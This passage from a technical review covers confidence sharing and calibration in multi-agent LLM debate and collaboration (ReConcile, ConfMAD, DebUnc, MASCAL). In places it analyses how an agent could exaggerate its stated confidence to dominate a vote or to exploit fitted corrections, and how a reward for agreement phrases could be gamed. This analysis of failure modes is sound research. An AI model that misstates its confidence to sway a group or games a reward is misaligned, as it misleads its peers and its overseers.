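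The rescaling contributed even less. On StrategyQA, raw confidence weights scored 0.78 and rescaled ones 0.79, a difference of one question in the sample. The gap was also one question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores were 0.84 and 0.85. Chen and colleagues chose the rescaled weights because they did best in this comparison, which biases it in their favour. A majority vote scored 0.76 on StrategyQA in the same comparison, so the paper has three figures for some form of majority vote, ranging from 76% to 77.7%, a spread about as large as the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

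Raw confidence may not have improved the vote at all. Each vote weighs at most 1 under the sum rule, so one agent can't outweigh two peers that agree with each other and are each at least 50% sure. On a yes/no question, agents should be at least that sure of the answer they choose. The two-question advantage over the majority vote must therefore come from agents that stated confidence below 0.5, replies without a usable answer, or chance differences between runs. Rescaled weights can overturn a majority, so their small gain could be real, but one or two questions are too few to tell.

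### What is left for the vote to decide

Chen and colleagues report that by round 3 the agents had reached consensus on every question. If so, the voting rule can't matter at that point, and confidence could affect the result only during the discussion. However, the paper's figures for each round suggest that some disagreement remained:

| Round | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
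| 0 (separate answers) | 71.0% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 1 | 71.3% | 77.7% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 78.7% |

If the agents had reached full consensus, all four numbers in the last row would be the same, but the group scored 1.7 points higher than its best members. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Whether or not consensus was complete, few questions were left for the final vote to settle.

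Most of the improvement came from the discussion. A weighted vote on the agents' answers before discussion was only 0.6 points better than Claude 2, and two rounds of discussion then added 4.7 points. Reading one another's confidences doesn't seem to explain that gain, since groups that saw confidences during discussion and then took a majority vote scored 77.1%, while groups that never saw them scored 77.7%.

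### Tests with newer models

The original experiments also left out an important baseline, a majority vote over the same number of separate answers from the same mix of models. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) included one in *Reasoning Consensus*, where they tested a version of ReConcile with four newer open models on 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic. Three rounds with four agents produce 12 answers, so they compared it with a majority vote over 12 answers that the same models gave without discussion. ReConcile scored 69.5% and the majority vote 69.0%, but ReConcile used 2.1 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

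The differences on individual tasks were larger than the average and went in both directions. ReConcile was about 5 points better than the vote on medical exam questions and 5.5 points worse on stories in which the model has to work out where a character would look for an object. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that on the stories the agents may have talked one another into the same mistake. Their version left out the grouping of answers and the sample explanations, both of which had mattered more than confidence in the original tests. This makes it a poor test of the complete system but a fairly good test of discussion with shared confidences, whose benefit over simple voting was close to zero on average.

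*CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reran ReConcile, with five small open models, up to five rounds and a plain majority vote at the end. Across eight sets of questions, the share on which the agents agreed rose from 94.0% after round 3 to 98.6% after round 5, but the average score fell from 67.3 to 63.7. Sun and colleagues blame overconfident agents that dominate the discussion while the others give in, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Scores also fell over the same two rounds, from 66.7 to 64.1, with a rival method in which agents review one another's answers, so long discussions may lower scores even when agents don't rely on one another's self-reported confidence.

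In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had each agent read only some of its peers' answers. When agents read only the peers with above-average stated confidence, the score was 62.1, slightly below the 62.7 of a similar debate without this selection. When agents rated one another's answers and read only the peers with above-average ratings, the score was 66.7. For these models, other agents' ratings of an answer were a better guide than the stated confidence of the agent that gave it.

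### What a claim of certainty can buy

ReConcile's rescaling gives a lone confident agent more power than raw scores would. Suppose two agents answer Yes with a confidence of 0.75 and a third answers No with 1.0. Under raw weights, Yes wins by 1.5 to 1.0. After rescaling, the two Yes votes are worth 0.3 each, and No wins by 1.0 to 0.6. No would still win if the third agent stated a confidence of 0.9, which is rescaled to 0.8.

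This is a deduction from the formula. Chen and colleagues did not test any agents that deliberately misstate their confidence, and in their experiments the rescaled vote did at least as well as the alternatives.

As with the log-odds rule, the extra weight helps the group if such claims are true and hurts it if they are not. If the third agent is right only 75% of the time when it states 1.0, the same accuracy as its peers, then Yes has a 75% chance of being correct (assuming independent errors and even prior odds), but the rescaled vote still picks No.

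The number of peers needed to outvote a claim of 1.0 depends on how much doubt those peers admit:

| Confidence of each peer | Peers needed, raw weights | Peers needed, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 11 |

Two peers at 0.95 confidence are as safe from an overconfident agent as before. Honest agents become vulnerable when they lower their stated confidence and the overconfident agent does not. But because each vote's weight is capped, enough peers can always outvote an agent that claims certainty, which is not true under the log-odds rule.

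Stated confidence can also rise without a better argument behind it. Chen and colleagues observed that their agents sounded more confident when the prompt included the sample explanations. On the seawater question, Bard at first reasoned that ten gallons weigh nearly twice as much as a six-year-old, and answered yes with a confidence of 0.7. With the samples in its prompt, it compared the volume of the water with that of a human body, concluded that the child would probably drown, and answered yes with 0.95. The second argument hardly addresses whether the water could crush the child, yet the rescaling would raise the weight of Bard's vote from 0.3 to 0.8. Both answers were correct, and this is a single example, but the voting rule would add the same weight if the increase reflected better evidence.

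CortexDebate uses a different table, which replaces every confidence of 0.8 or more with 0.8 and everything from 0.6 to below 0.8 with 0.6. Sun and colleagues use these numbers to help decide which peers an agent reads, not to weight the final vote. If ReConcile's vote used them, an agent would gain nothing by claiming 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the two agents at 0.75 would beat the one claiming 1.0 by 1.2 to 0.8.

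Neither table accounts for differences between models, because each applies the same correction to every agent. Suppose one agent usually states a confidence of 0.95 and another 0.75, and both are right 75% of the time. They deserve equal weight, but ReConcile gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.3, so the second agent has less influence because it reported its accuracy correctly. Avoiding this requires a correction fitted to each model's own answers, as in ConfMAD.

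## ConfMAD: recalibrating confidence before agents exchange it

ConfMAD is a debate system that corrects each model's confidence separately, using that model's own past answers, before any peer sees it. Lin and Hooi (2025) built it because ordinary debate often failed to use what the better-informed agent knew, as they explain in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. When two models debated without sharing confidence, they agreed on the right answer less than half the time if only one of them had started with it.

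### Two signals and three corrections

ConfMAD can use either of two kinds of confidence. One is a verbalized score from 0 to 100. The other is probability-based and comes from the tokens of the final answer. If the model gave the $n$ answer tokens probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its confidence is

$$s = \Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

The root corrects for length. Three tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.73, but the confidence is still 0.9.

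This formula ignores the reasoning that comes before the answer. That reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer tokens are highly probable even if the reasoning is wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. On a hard set where Llama 3.1 8B was right 35% of the time, its ECE was 0.615 when the formula used only the answer tokens and 0.320 when it used the whole response.

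To fit the corrections, Lin and Hooi set aside 200 to 1,000 questions from each benchmark and had each model answer them alone. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to the resulting record of right and wrong answers:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sigma(As + B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}}$$

$A$ sets how steeply the corrected confidence rises with the raw score $s$, and $B$ shifts the whole curve up or down. The other two corrections are histogram binning and temperature scaling, both described earlier. Temperature scaling works only on the probability-based signal. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the adjusted probability is

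$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and so lowers high confidences.

Suppose Platt scaling gives one agent $A = 6$ and $B = -5.2$, and another, less overconfident agent $A = 6$ and $B = -4$. If the first reports 0.95 and the second 0.90, the corrected values are 0.62 and 0.80, so the second agent is now the more confident one. Each agent's own answers keep the same order of confidence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged. Platt scaling can therefore make an agent's confidence comparable with that of its peers without making it better at separating the agent's right answers from its wrong ones.

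### The debate

Both agents first answer alone. They then debate for two rounds, taking turns, so the second speaker in each round has already read the first speaker's new message. Each message contains an argument, an answer and a corrected confidence. The prompt tells agents to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION" to the confidence scores because they reflect each debater's reliability, and to examine answers with low scores more closely. The final answer is that of the most confident agent, with ties broken at random.

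One of the published debates is about which crops farmers grew at Yangshao sites in ancient China. GPT-4o-mini chose an option that included maize, with a confidence of 71. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out maize because it comes from the Americas, and chose another option with a confidence of 85. GPT-4o-mini then switched, mostly because of this good argument. But in the last round it also cited a confidence of 92 for Llama, whose actual scores were 85 and 84. Llama cited its own 85 as evidence that its argument was reliable.

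### What sharing and correcting confidence added

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4, all from 2024, and tested each pair on four benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH (competition problems) and BIGGSM (long calculations). The table shows accuracy on MMLU with Phi-4 and the unweighted average accuracy over all eight combinations of partner and benchmark.

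| Confidence shared | MMLU with Phi-4 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| Probability-based, raw | 80.1% | 74.4% |
| Probability-based, Platt scaling | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Probability-based, temperature scaling | 83.3% | 75.7% |
| Probability-based, histogram binning | 83.4% | 75.1% |
| Verbalized, raw | 82.9% | 75.1% |
| Verbalized, Platt scaling | 83.4% | 76.3% |
| Verbalized, histogram binning | 81.5% | 74.1% |

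On average, sharing raw confidence improved accuracy by about 2 points, and Platt scaling added another 1 to 2. Platt scaling helped more than that on MMLU with Phi-4, where sharing raw probability-based confidence was slightly worse than sharing none, and sharing the scaled confidence was clearly better.

Recalibrating confidence did not always help. Platt scaling beat raw confidence in 12 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. Histogram binning did worse than raw confidence in 11 of the 16, including seven of the eight that used verbalized scores. On MATH with Llama, raw confidence beat every recalibration method. Debate did not always beat a single agent either. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% on BIGGSM, higher than any version of its debate with GPT-4o-mini.

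Most of the gain came from the discussion rather than the final choice between answers. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 reached 80.6% and 80.4% accuracy after debating without sharing confidence, and 83.3% and 82.7% after debating with Platt-scaled probabilities. Picking between their final answers at random would have given 83.0%, and picking the more confident agent's answer gave 83.5%. Over all eight tests, sharing the scaled probabilities raised the agents' average accuracy by 3.2 points, and the final choice added about 0.5. In ReConcile, by contrast, showing agents one another's confidence had no visible benefit during the discussion.

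Part of the 3.2-point difference may come from the prompt, because the version without confidence also left out the instruction to look harder at doubtful answers. That instruction could help even if the scores were uninformative. A debate with randomly assigned scores would have separated the two effects.

### When the wrong agent is more confident

To see why the raw scores failed on MMLU with Phi-4, Lin and Hooi computed a win rate, the share of questions on which the right agent was more confident than the wrong one. They counted only questions where exactly one of the two agents was right and their confidences differed.

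| Probability-based confidence | Win rate before debate | Win rate after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.608 (129 of 212) | 0.273 (27 of 99) |
| Platt scaling | 0.668 (263 of 394) | 0.575 (100 of 174) |

A coin flip would give 0.5. After one round on raw scores, the group would have done much better by following the less confident agent. If the debate had stopped there, choosing by raw confidence would have gotten about 22 fewer questions right out of 2,000 than a coin flip, while choosing by Platt-scaled confidence would have gotten 13 more right, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

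Some drop in the win rate is expected. When the more confident agent is right, its partner often gives in, so the more confident agent is wrong in a disproportionate share of the disagreements that remain.

A second problem with raw scores is that they probably often tie. Before the debate, the agents' confidences differed on 394 such questions after Platt scaling, but on only 212 with raw scores. Since the models and questions were the same, the raw scores were probably tied in nearly half of the disagreements, most likely at or near 100. Platt scaling breaks these ties because it corrects each model's scores separately. If both agents report 100, the agent that was right more often at that score on the held-out questions gets the higher corrected value. Platt scaling may therefore help partly by showing the group which model is generally more accurate.

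Lin and Hooi conclude that confidence helps a debate only if each agent's score reflects what it knows about the question at hand and different models' scores are on a comparable scale. Platt scaling addresses only the second condition. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026), which studies how to combine text generators of a different design, also warns that comparing raw confidence favours whichever model is overconfident. Its method has every model score each candidate text, so that no model's text is judged only by that model's own confidence.

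Histogram binning can break both conditions. It gives all scores in a bin the same value, which erases the differences between them. That value is also unreliable when the bin contains few past answers. Lin and Hooi suspect that on BBH it lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence too much, leaving it well below Phi-4's even when GPT-4o-mini was right. The worst case was BIGGSM with Phi-4 and verbalized scores, where 26 disagreements with unequal scores remained after one round and the more confident agent was wrong in every one. The group's final accuracy was 67.5%, below the 69.3% it reached without confidence scores.

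The win rate doesn't fully explain accuracy. On MATH with Llama, raw verbalized confidence had a first-round win rate of 0.421 but the highest accuracy of any version. Lin and Hooi attribute such cases to tied scores, which the win rate leaves out.

### DebUnc: how much a perfect signal would gain

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024), an earlier system, tested what happens when the first condition is fully met. Three copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. Because all three agents were the same model, differences in calibration between models could not affect the result.

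Yoffe and colleagues estimated each agent's uncertainty from its token probabilities, mainly by their average entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. They shared this estimate with the other agents in two ways. In the first, they wrote it into the prompt as a confidence score from 1 to 10. In the second, they changed the receiving model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They multiplied the weights on each agent's message by the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled them to keep the total the same. For example, if three messages each have a weight of 0.2 and one agent is half as uncertain as the others, the weight on its message rises to 0.3 and the other two fall to 0.15.

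Another experiment used an "oracle" signal, which assigned high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones based on the answer key. Accuracy without any confidence signal was 53%.

| Signal | Written into the prompt | Applied to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 54% | 55% |
| Oracle | 57% | 67% |

The gains from entropy were small, as expected from its average AUROC of 0.627, not far above chance. Even when the oracle's prompt in effect marked every answer as right or wrong, accuracy rose by only 4 points, so these agents made poor use of confidence they read as text. The 14-point gain from attention is an upper bound, obtained by multiplying the weights on wrong messages by 0.00001, which practically hid them from the agents. With Llama 3 8B, the oracle raised accuracy from 63% to 67% through the prompt and to 72% through attention.

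Better confidence estimates would therefore help such a group less than hoped unless its agents also learned to use them. A later section covers training agents both to estimate confidence and to use it, including the approach of *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). Groups built on commercial models also can't change the models' attention or use the internal interventions described earlier.

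### What confidence the whole group should report

ConfMAD's final answer comes with the confidence of the agent that gave it, whether its partner agreed or not. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, instead compute a confidence for the pair. They first correct each agent's scores with beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling. After one round of debate, an agent's new answer replaces its first one only if its confidence has risen by more than a threshold, which they fit on validation data. The agents' remaining confidences, converted to log-odds $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, then give the group's confidence:

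$$c = \begin{cases}\sigma\bigl(w(\ell_1 + \ell_2)\bigr) & \text{if the agents agree}\\ \sigma\bigl(w\,|\ell_1 - \ell_2|\bigr) & \text{if they disagree}\end{cases}$$

If the agents disagree, the group takes the more confident agent's answer. The factor $w$, also fitted on validation data, discounts for overlap in the agents' evidence. With $w = 1$, which assumes independence, two agents that agree at 0.8 give the group a confidence of 0.94. The median fitted value was 0.65, which lowers this to 0.86. If one agent at 0.8 disagrees with another at 0.6, the same change in $w$ lowers the group's confidence from 0.73 to 0.65.

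Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairings of small and mid-sized open models on five datasets. The fitted $w$ was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, and the discount cut ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for probability-based confidence. The group's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single agent's confidence or that of an ordinary debate.

Elahi and colleagues compared their method's accuracy with that of a version of ConfMAD's rule of following the most confident agent. The rule scored 3 to 8 points below the better single agent on four datasets and about 4 points above it on MMLU. Ordinary debate had almost the same losses and gains, so the debate is a more likely cause than the rule. The comparison also didn't test the full ConfMAD system, because the agents never saw each other's confidence, and most of ConfMAD's gain came from sharing it. Their own method stayed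 within about a point of the better single agent on three datasets and beat it by 2 to 3 points on the other two, probably because its threshold lets agents keep their first answers.

### Where fitted corrections fail

Lin and Hooi fitted their corrections to answers that agents gave alone, but applied them to confidences that agents reported after reading their peers' responses. This worked well for probability-based confidence. With Platt scaling, its ECE averaged 0.03 both on the held-out questions and for the groups' final answers. The ECE of verbalized confidence, also with Platt scaling, rose from 0.04 on the held-out questions to 0.10 for the final answers. That is still much better than the 0.23 of raw verbalized scores, but the rise suggests that reading peers' responses changes how an agent's stated confidence relates to its accuracy.

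Other experiments support this. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 5.5 points during debates that ended in a right answer and by 10.5 points during those that ended in a wrong one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 after a round of debate were right 63% of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time. An increasing curve such as Platt scaling can't correct this reversal, because it always maps a higher stated confidence to a higher adjusted one.

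Corrections also transfer badly between tasks and models. Afrin and Shihab had language models judge whether answers to questions from eight benchmarks were correct. Platt scaling fitted on one benchmark worsened the Brier score on another in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 checked answers from the new benchmark worsened it in 9%. Ma and colleagues applied corrections fitted to Qwen3 4B to Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of mathematics problems, and Llama's ECE rose by 0.46 or 0.66, depending on the method. They also found that about 50 checked answers from the right model and task improved calibration substantially, so refitting is practical wherever someone can check answers. MARGIN, covered in its own section below, keeps updating its correction during use.

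Even well-corrected confidence can lead to a poor choice if the group follows only its most confident member. Suppose two agents say Yes at 0.85 and a third says No at 0.90. If all three are calibrated and independent, Yes is 78% likely to be right, but ConfMAD's rule picks No. In a smaller test with three agents, Lin and Hooi found that sharing confidence still helped, but less than with two. The rule is also little help when agents report the same confidence. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), this happened across the whole team in more than half of the teams built from two of the three models tested.

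Platt scaling limits what an overconfident agent can gain by claiming certainty. In the earlier example, the first agent's corrected confidence can't exceed 0.69, even if it reports 1.0. But the limit depends on how the agent behaved on the held-out questions. If an agent stated its confidence carefully there and exaggerates later, the scaling still treats its reports as reliable, and one exaggerated report is enough to decide any disagreement left after the debate. Lin and Hooi did not test agents that do this.

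## Training agents to state confidence and to use that of their peers

ConfMAD corrects an agent's confidence score after the agent states it and relies on the other agents to use the corrected score sensibly. The DebUnc experiments suggest that untrained agents often don't. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, tries to solve both problems by training agents to state better confidence scores and to revise their answers using their peers' scores.

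### Why debate alone may not help

Zhu and colleagues start from a theorem that Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it has read, including its own. Suppose the counts total $S$, the correct answer has a share $p$ of them, and all $N$ agents hold the same belief. On average $Np$ of the agents answer correctly, so the expected new share is

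$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + Np}{S + N} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates move towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

The theorem concerns the average agent, and debate can still make a vote less accurate. Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each starts with ten counts, six of them for the correct answer. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 67.5% of the time, because all five agents have updated on the same first-round answers, which may favor the right or wrong answer by chance.

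Choi and colleagues' experiments roughly fit the theory. With five copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, a vote without debate averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. That gap comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate averaged 73.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote was about 2.5 points ahead even without the arithmetic problems.

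The model leaves out the arguments, which are the main reason to hold a debate. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the theorem with a rival theory in which debate can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with a response that clearly points to the truth. They argue that both are right, because debate is neutral when agents are interchangeable and helps when some responses carry better evidence than others. The choice of language model also matters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found no improvement over the rounds with Qwen2.5 3B but a lasting improvement with the newer Qwen3 4B. The newer model's debates averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 separate answers, though most of that difference comes from one set of 60 questions on morality.

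### Adding confidence to the counts

Zhu and colleagues change one thing in the model. Each answer now adds its agent's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a full count. If the agents that answered correctly have a total confidence of $C_R$ and the others $C_W$, the new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + C_R}{S + C_R + C_W}$$

Multiplying out shows that $p'$ is larger than $p$ exactly when

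$$\frac{C_R}{C_R + C_W} > p$$

So belief moves towards the truth when the correct answer's share of the confidence is larger than its current share of the belief. Suppose each agent is right with probability $p$, and states confidence $c_R$ when it is right and $c_W$ when it is wrong. The correct answer's expected share of the confidence is then about $pc_R/(pc_R + (1-p)c_W)$, which is larger than $p$ only if $c_R > c_W$.

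In the earlier example, belief in the correct answer starts at 60%. Suppose three of the five agents answer correctly, as expected:

| Confidence of the three right agents | Confidence of the two wrong agents | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 60.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 56.4% |

Overconfidence that all agents share does no harm in the first row, as in a weighted vote. For identical agents, the drift depends on discrimination (whether agents are more confident when right than when wrong), not on calibration. In the last row, the wrong agents are more confident, so the same mechanism moves the group towards error.

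The paper's theorem states the condition in terms of average confidence. This is only approximately correct, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Belief can drift away from the right answer if right agents are only slightly more confident on average than wrong ones and their confidence varies much more.

A bigger problem is that the condition has to hold on the question being debated. Across a whole benchmark, an agent can be more confident on average when it is right and still be most confident on the questions where it shares a misconception with its peers. On those questions, weighting by confidence makes the debate worse.

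Confidence is one way to produce a drift. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues, using nearly the same model, that training agents to criticize a debate's content can produce one without confidence scores.

### The two training steps

The first step teaches an agent to state a calibrated score from 0 to 10. After a short round of supervised training, in which the target scores came from agreement among repeated answers, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 10,000 hard questions. With the score mapped to a number $w$ between 0 and 1, and $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is proportional to

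$$z\ln w + (1-z)\ln(1-w)$$

This is a proper scoring rule. An agent that states 0.9 gets −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, so the rule heavily penalizes exaggeration. An earlier attempt to train on ordinary questions failed because the models were right so often that many responses were correct answers with a score of 10, which left little to learn from.

In the second step, the agent reads its peers' reasoning, answers and scores, then revises its own answer. The reward combines correctness with the same confidence term, but doesn't directly measure whether the agent gave its peers' scores sensible weight. The agent learns to weight them sensibly only to the extent that doing so leads to more right answers.

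During this step, agents began to ignore their peers and output only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a reward bonus for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This is a weak fix because an agent can earn the bonus by mentioning its peers without using anything they wrote. The fact that agents began ignoring their peers also suggests that considering peers' answers added little to their reward.

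Rewarding calibration and correctness together can lower accuracy. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), increasing the weight on a Brier-score reward made a single reasoning model better calibrated but less accurate. For Zhu and colleagues, accuracy was about a point higher for both models after the first step.

### How much the training gained

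Zhu and colleagues had five copies of either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B debate for five rounds. They trained the models on four benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge, and tested them on the same four plus two science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge.

On hard questions, the first step reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.217 to 0.153 and raised its AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754. Llama's ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.167 and its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.763. Both models' confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though it was still noticeably miscalibrated. The paper also reports a Brier score of 0.046 for Qwen. An ordinary Brier score can't be that low at this AUROC with 58% of answers correct, so this one isn't comparable with the Brier scores elsewhere in this section.

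Zhu and colleagues also tested starting debates with more varied answers, which requires no training. The system samples ten answers and starts the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The table gives unweighted averages over the six benchmarks.

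| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, with training but no confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied starting answers and confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

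Confidence training alone beat ordinary debate by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama, but part of that gain could come from any training on similar questions. The fifth row controls for this with agents trained to combine their peers' answers without using confidence. Confidence added 2.0 points over that control for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Varying the starting answers, without any training, achieved most of the improvement over ordinary debate, but it added little or nothing after confidence training.

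The full system beat the majority vote by only about 2 points. The debate generates 25 answers, while the vote used five. As in the original ReConcile tests, the debate was not compared with a vote over the same number of answers.

It is also unclear how much the agents used one another's scores. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether accuracy fell when the scores were hidden or scrambled after training. In the one debate turn they print in full, about the phase of a Moon that sets at noon, the agent switched to the correct answer. Only one peer had given that answer, with a score of 2, and no other agent's score was lower. The agent explained that this peer's reasoning was "particularly strong", and raised its own score from 3 to 8.

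### The experiments on human pairs

The idea of sharing confidence comes partly from a study of people. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of volunteers two very brief displays, one of which contained a slightly brighter target. Each person decided alone which display had the target. If the two people disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer.

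A person's sensitivity $s$ measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in contrast. Bahrami and colleagues proposed that people share how strong the signal looked relative to their own noise, which they experience as confidence, and that the pair adds the two values. The signals then add up to $s_1 + s_2$, while the two independent sources of noise together grow only by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the pair's sensitivity is

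$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The pair beats its better member if this exceeds $s_{\max}$, which requires

$$\frac{s_{\min}}{s_{\max}} > \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$$

Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, so the better member should decide alone. This happens even when both people report their confidence accurately, because the reported confidence doesn't show whether a person saw a weak signal clearly or a strong signal through a lot of noise. A pair that shared both the signal strength and the noise level would reach $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$ and never do worse than its better member.

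The results fit the formula well. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similar ability outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The advantage disappeared on those trials, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member. In two further experiments, pairs that could exchange only their choices gained nothing, even with feedback after every trial, while pairs that talked but never got feedback still gained. Bahrami and colleagues inferred the exchange of confidence from how well the formula fit rather than asking for numerical ratings.

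Zhu and colleagues' debates are a favourable case because copies of one model are equally able. The human results suggest that in groups of strong and weak models, the weaker members may hurt the group's performance even when every member states its confidence honestly. But the threshold of 0.41 is specific to this model of perception and shouldn't be applied directly to language models.

### Confidence passed from one agent to the next

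In many systems, agents divide a task instead of debating the same question. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train agents for this kind of work with a method called MASCAL. They tested three arrangements:

- **Handoff:** one agent researches part of a question and passes a report to a second agent, which finishes the job.
- **Fusion:** two agents research the same part separately, and a third combines their reports and finishes the job.
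- **Review:** one agent answers the whole question and another checks the answer.

Each agent gives its answer and then writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it. The system then computes a probability from the raw scores, $z_H$ and $z_L$, that the model gives to two special tokens meaning high and low confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

One reward trains the first agent to answer correctly. Another, based on the Brier score, trains it to write a more informative analysis, and a third training signal directly adjusts the probability it states. The first agent's training then stops, and the second agent learns from the first agent's reports. To teach the second agent to use the confidence it receives, Fan and colleagues compare the probability of each word it writes with and without that confidence, and give more weight in training to the words whose probability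 changes most.

They built all the agents from Qwen3 8B and retrained Zhu and colleagues' method for comparison. The table shows average accuracy, followed by the Brier score of the final answer (lower is better).

| Method | Handoff | Fusion | Review, logic | Review, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without confidence | 47.5% / 0.450 | 54.8% / 0.397 | 73.9% / 0.227 | 72.9% / 0.261 |
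| ConfMAD | 46.8% / 0.393 | 48.4% / 0.394 | 63.4% / 0.334 | 52.4% / 0.465 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 49.8% / 0.292 | 50.1% / 0.286 | 69.5% / 0.302 | 65.3% / 0.344 |
| MASCAL | 59.0% / 0.195 | 61.5% / 0.194 | 76.6% / 0.149 | 78.7% / 0.082 |

If MASCAL's agents had always stated their average accuracy on each test set, their Brier scores would have been about 0.24, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.15. The confidence they stated was therefore informative in all four settings, especially in mathematics. The low scores of the two debate methods are weak evidence of how well they work in debates, because they were not designed for dividing up tasks.

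Fan and colleagues also ran the test missing from Zhu and colleagues' paper, hiding the first agent's confidence from the second in the trained system. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.0% in the handoff setting and from 61.5% to 55.0% in fusion, close to the results of training without confidence. Most of the improvement in these two settings therefore seems to depend on the shared confidence. In review, hiding it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in logic and 1.3 in mathematics, so most of MASCAL's advantage there must come from something else in the training. A reviewer can check the solution itself, so the confidence matters less.

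The way the system obtained the confidence scores also mattered. When agents wrote their confidence as text, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, handoff accuracy was 50.0%. On logic questions, these scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, even after calibration training.

The final confidence can also show which answers need more work. When Fan and colleagues sent the least confident 20% of answers back for another round of searching, overall accuracy rose by 0.74 points in the handoff setting and 0.66 in fusion. Rechecking a random 20% instead changed accuracy by −0.17 and +0.09 points. The gains from rechecking the least confident answers are small, about three or four extra right answers for every 100 rechecked. Withholding doubtful answers had a larger effect. Accuracy on the most confident 20% of answers was between 86% and 97%, depending on the task.

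### Trusting a peer without the same training

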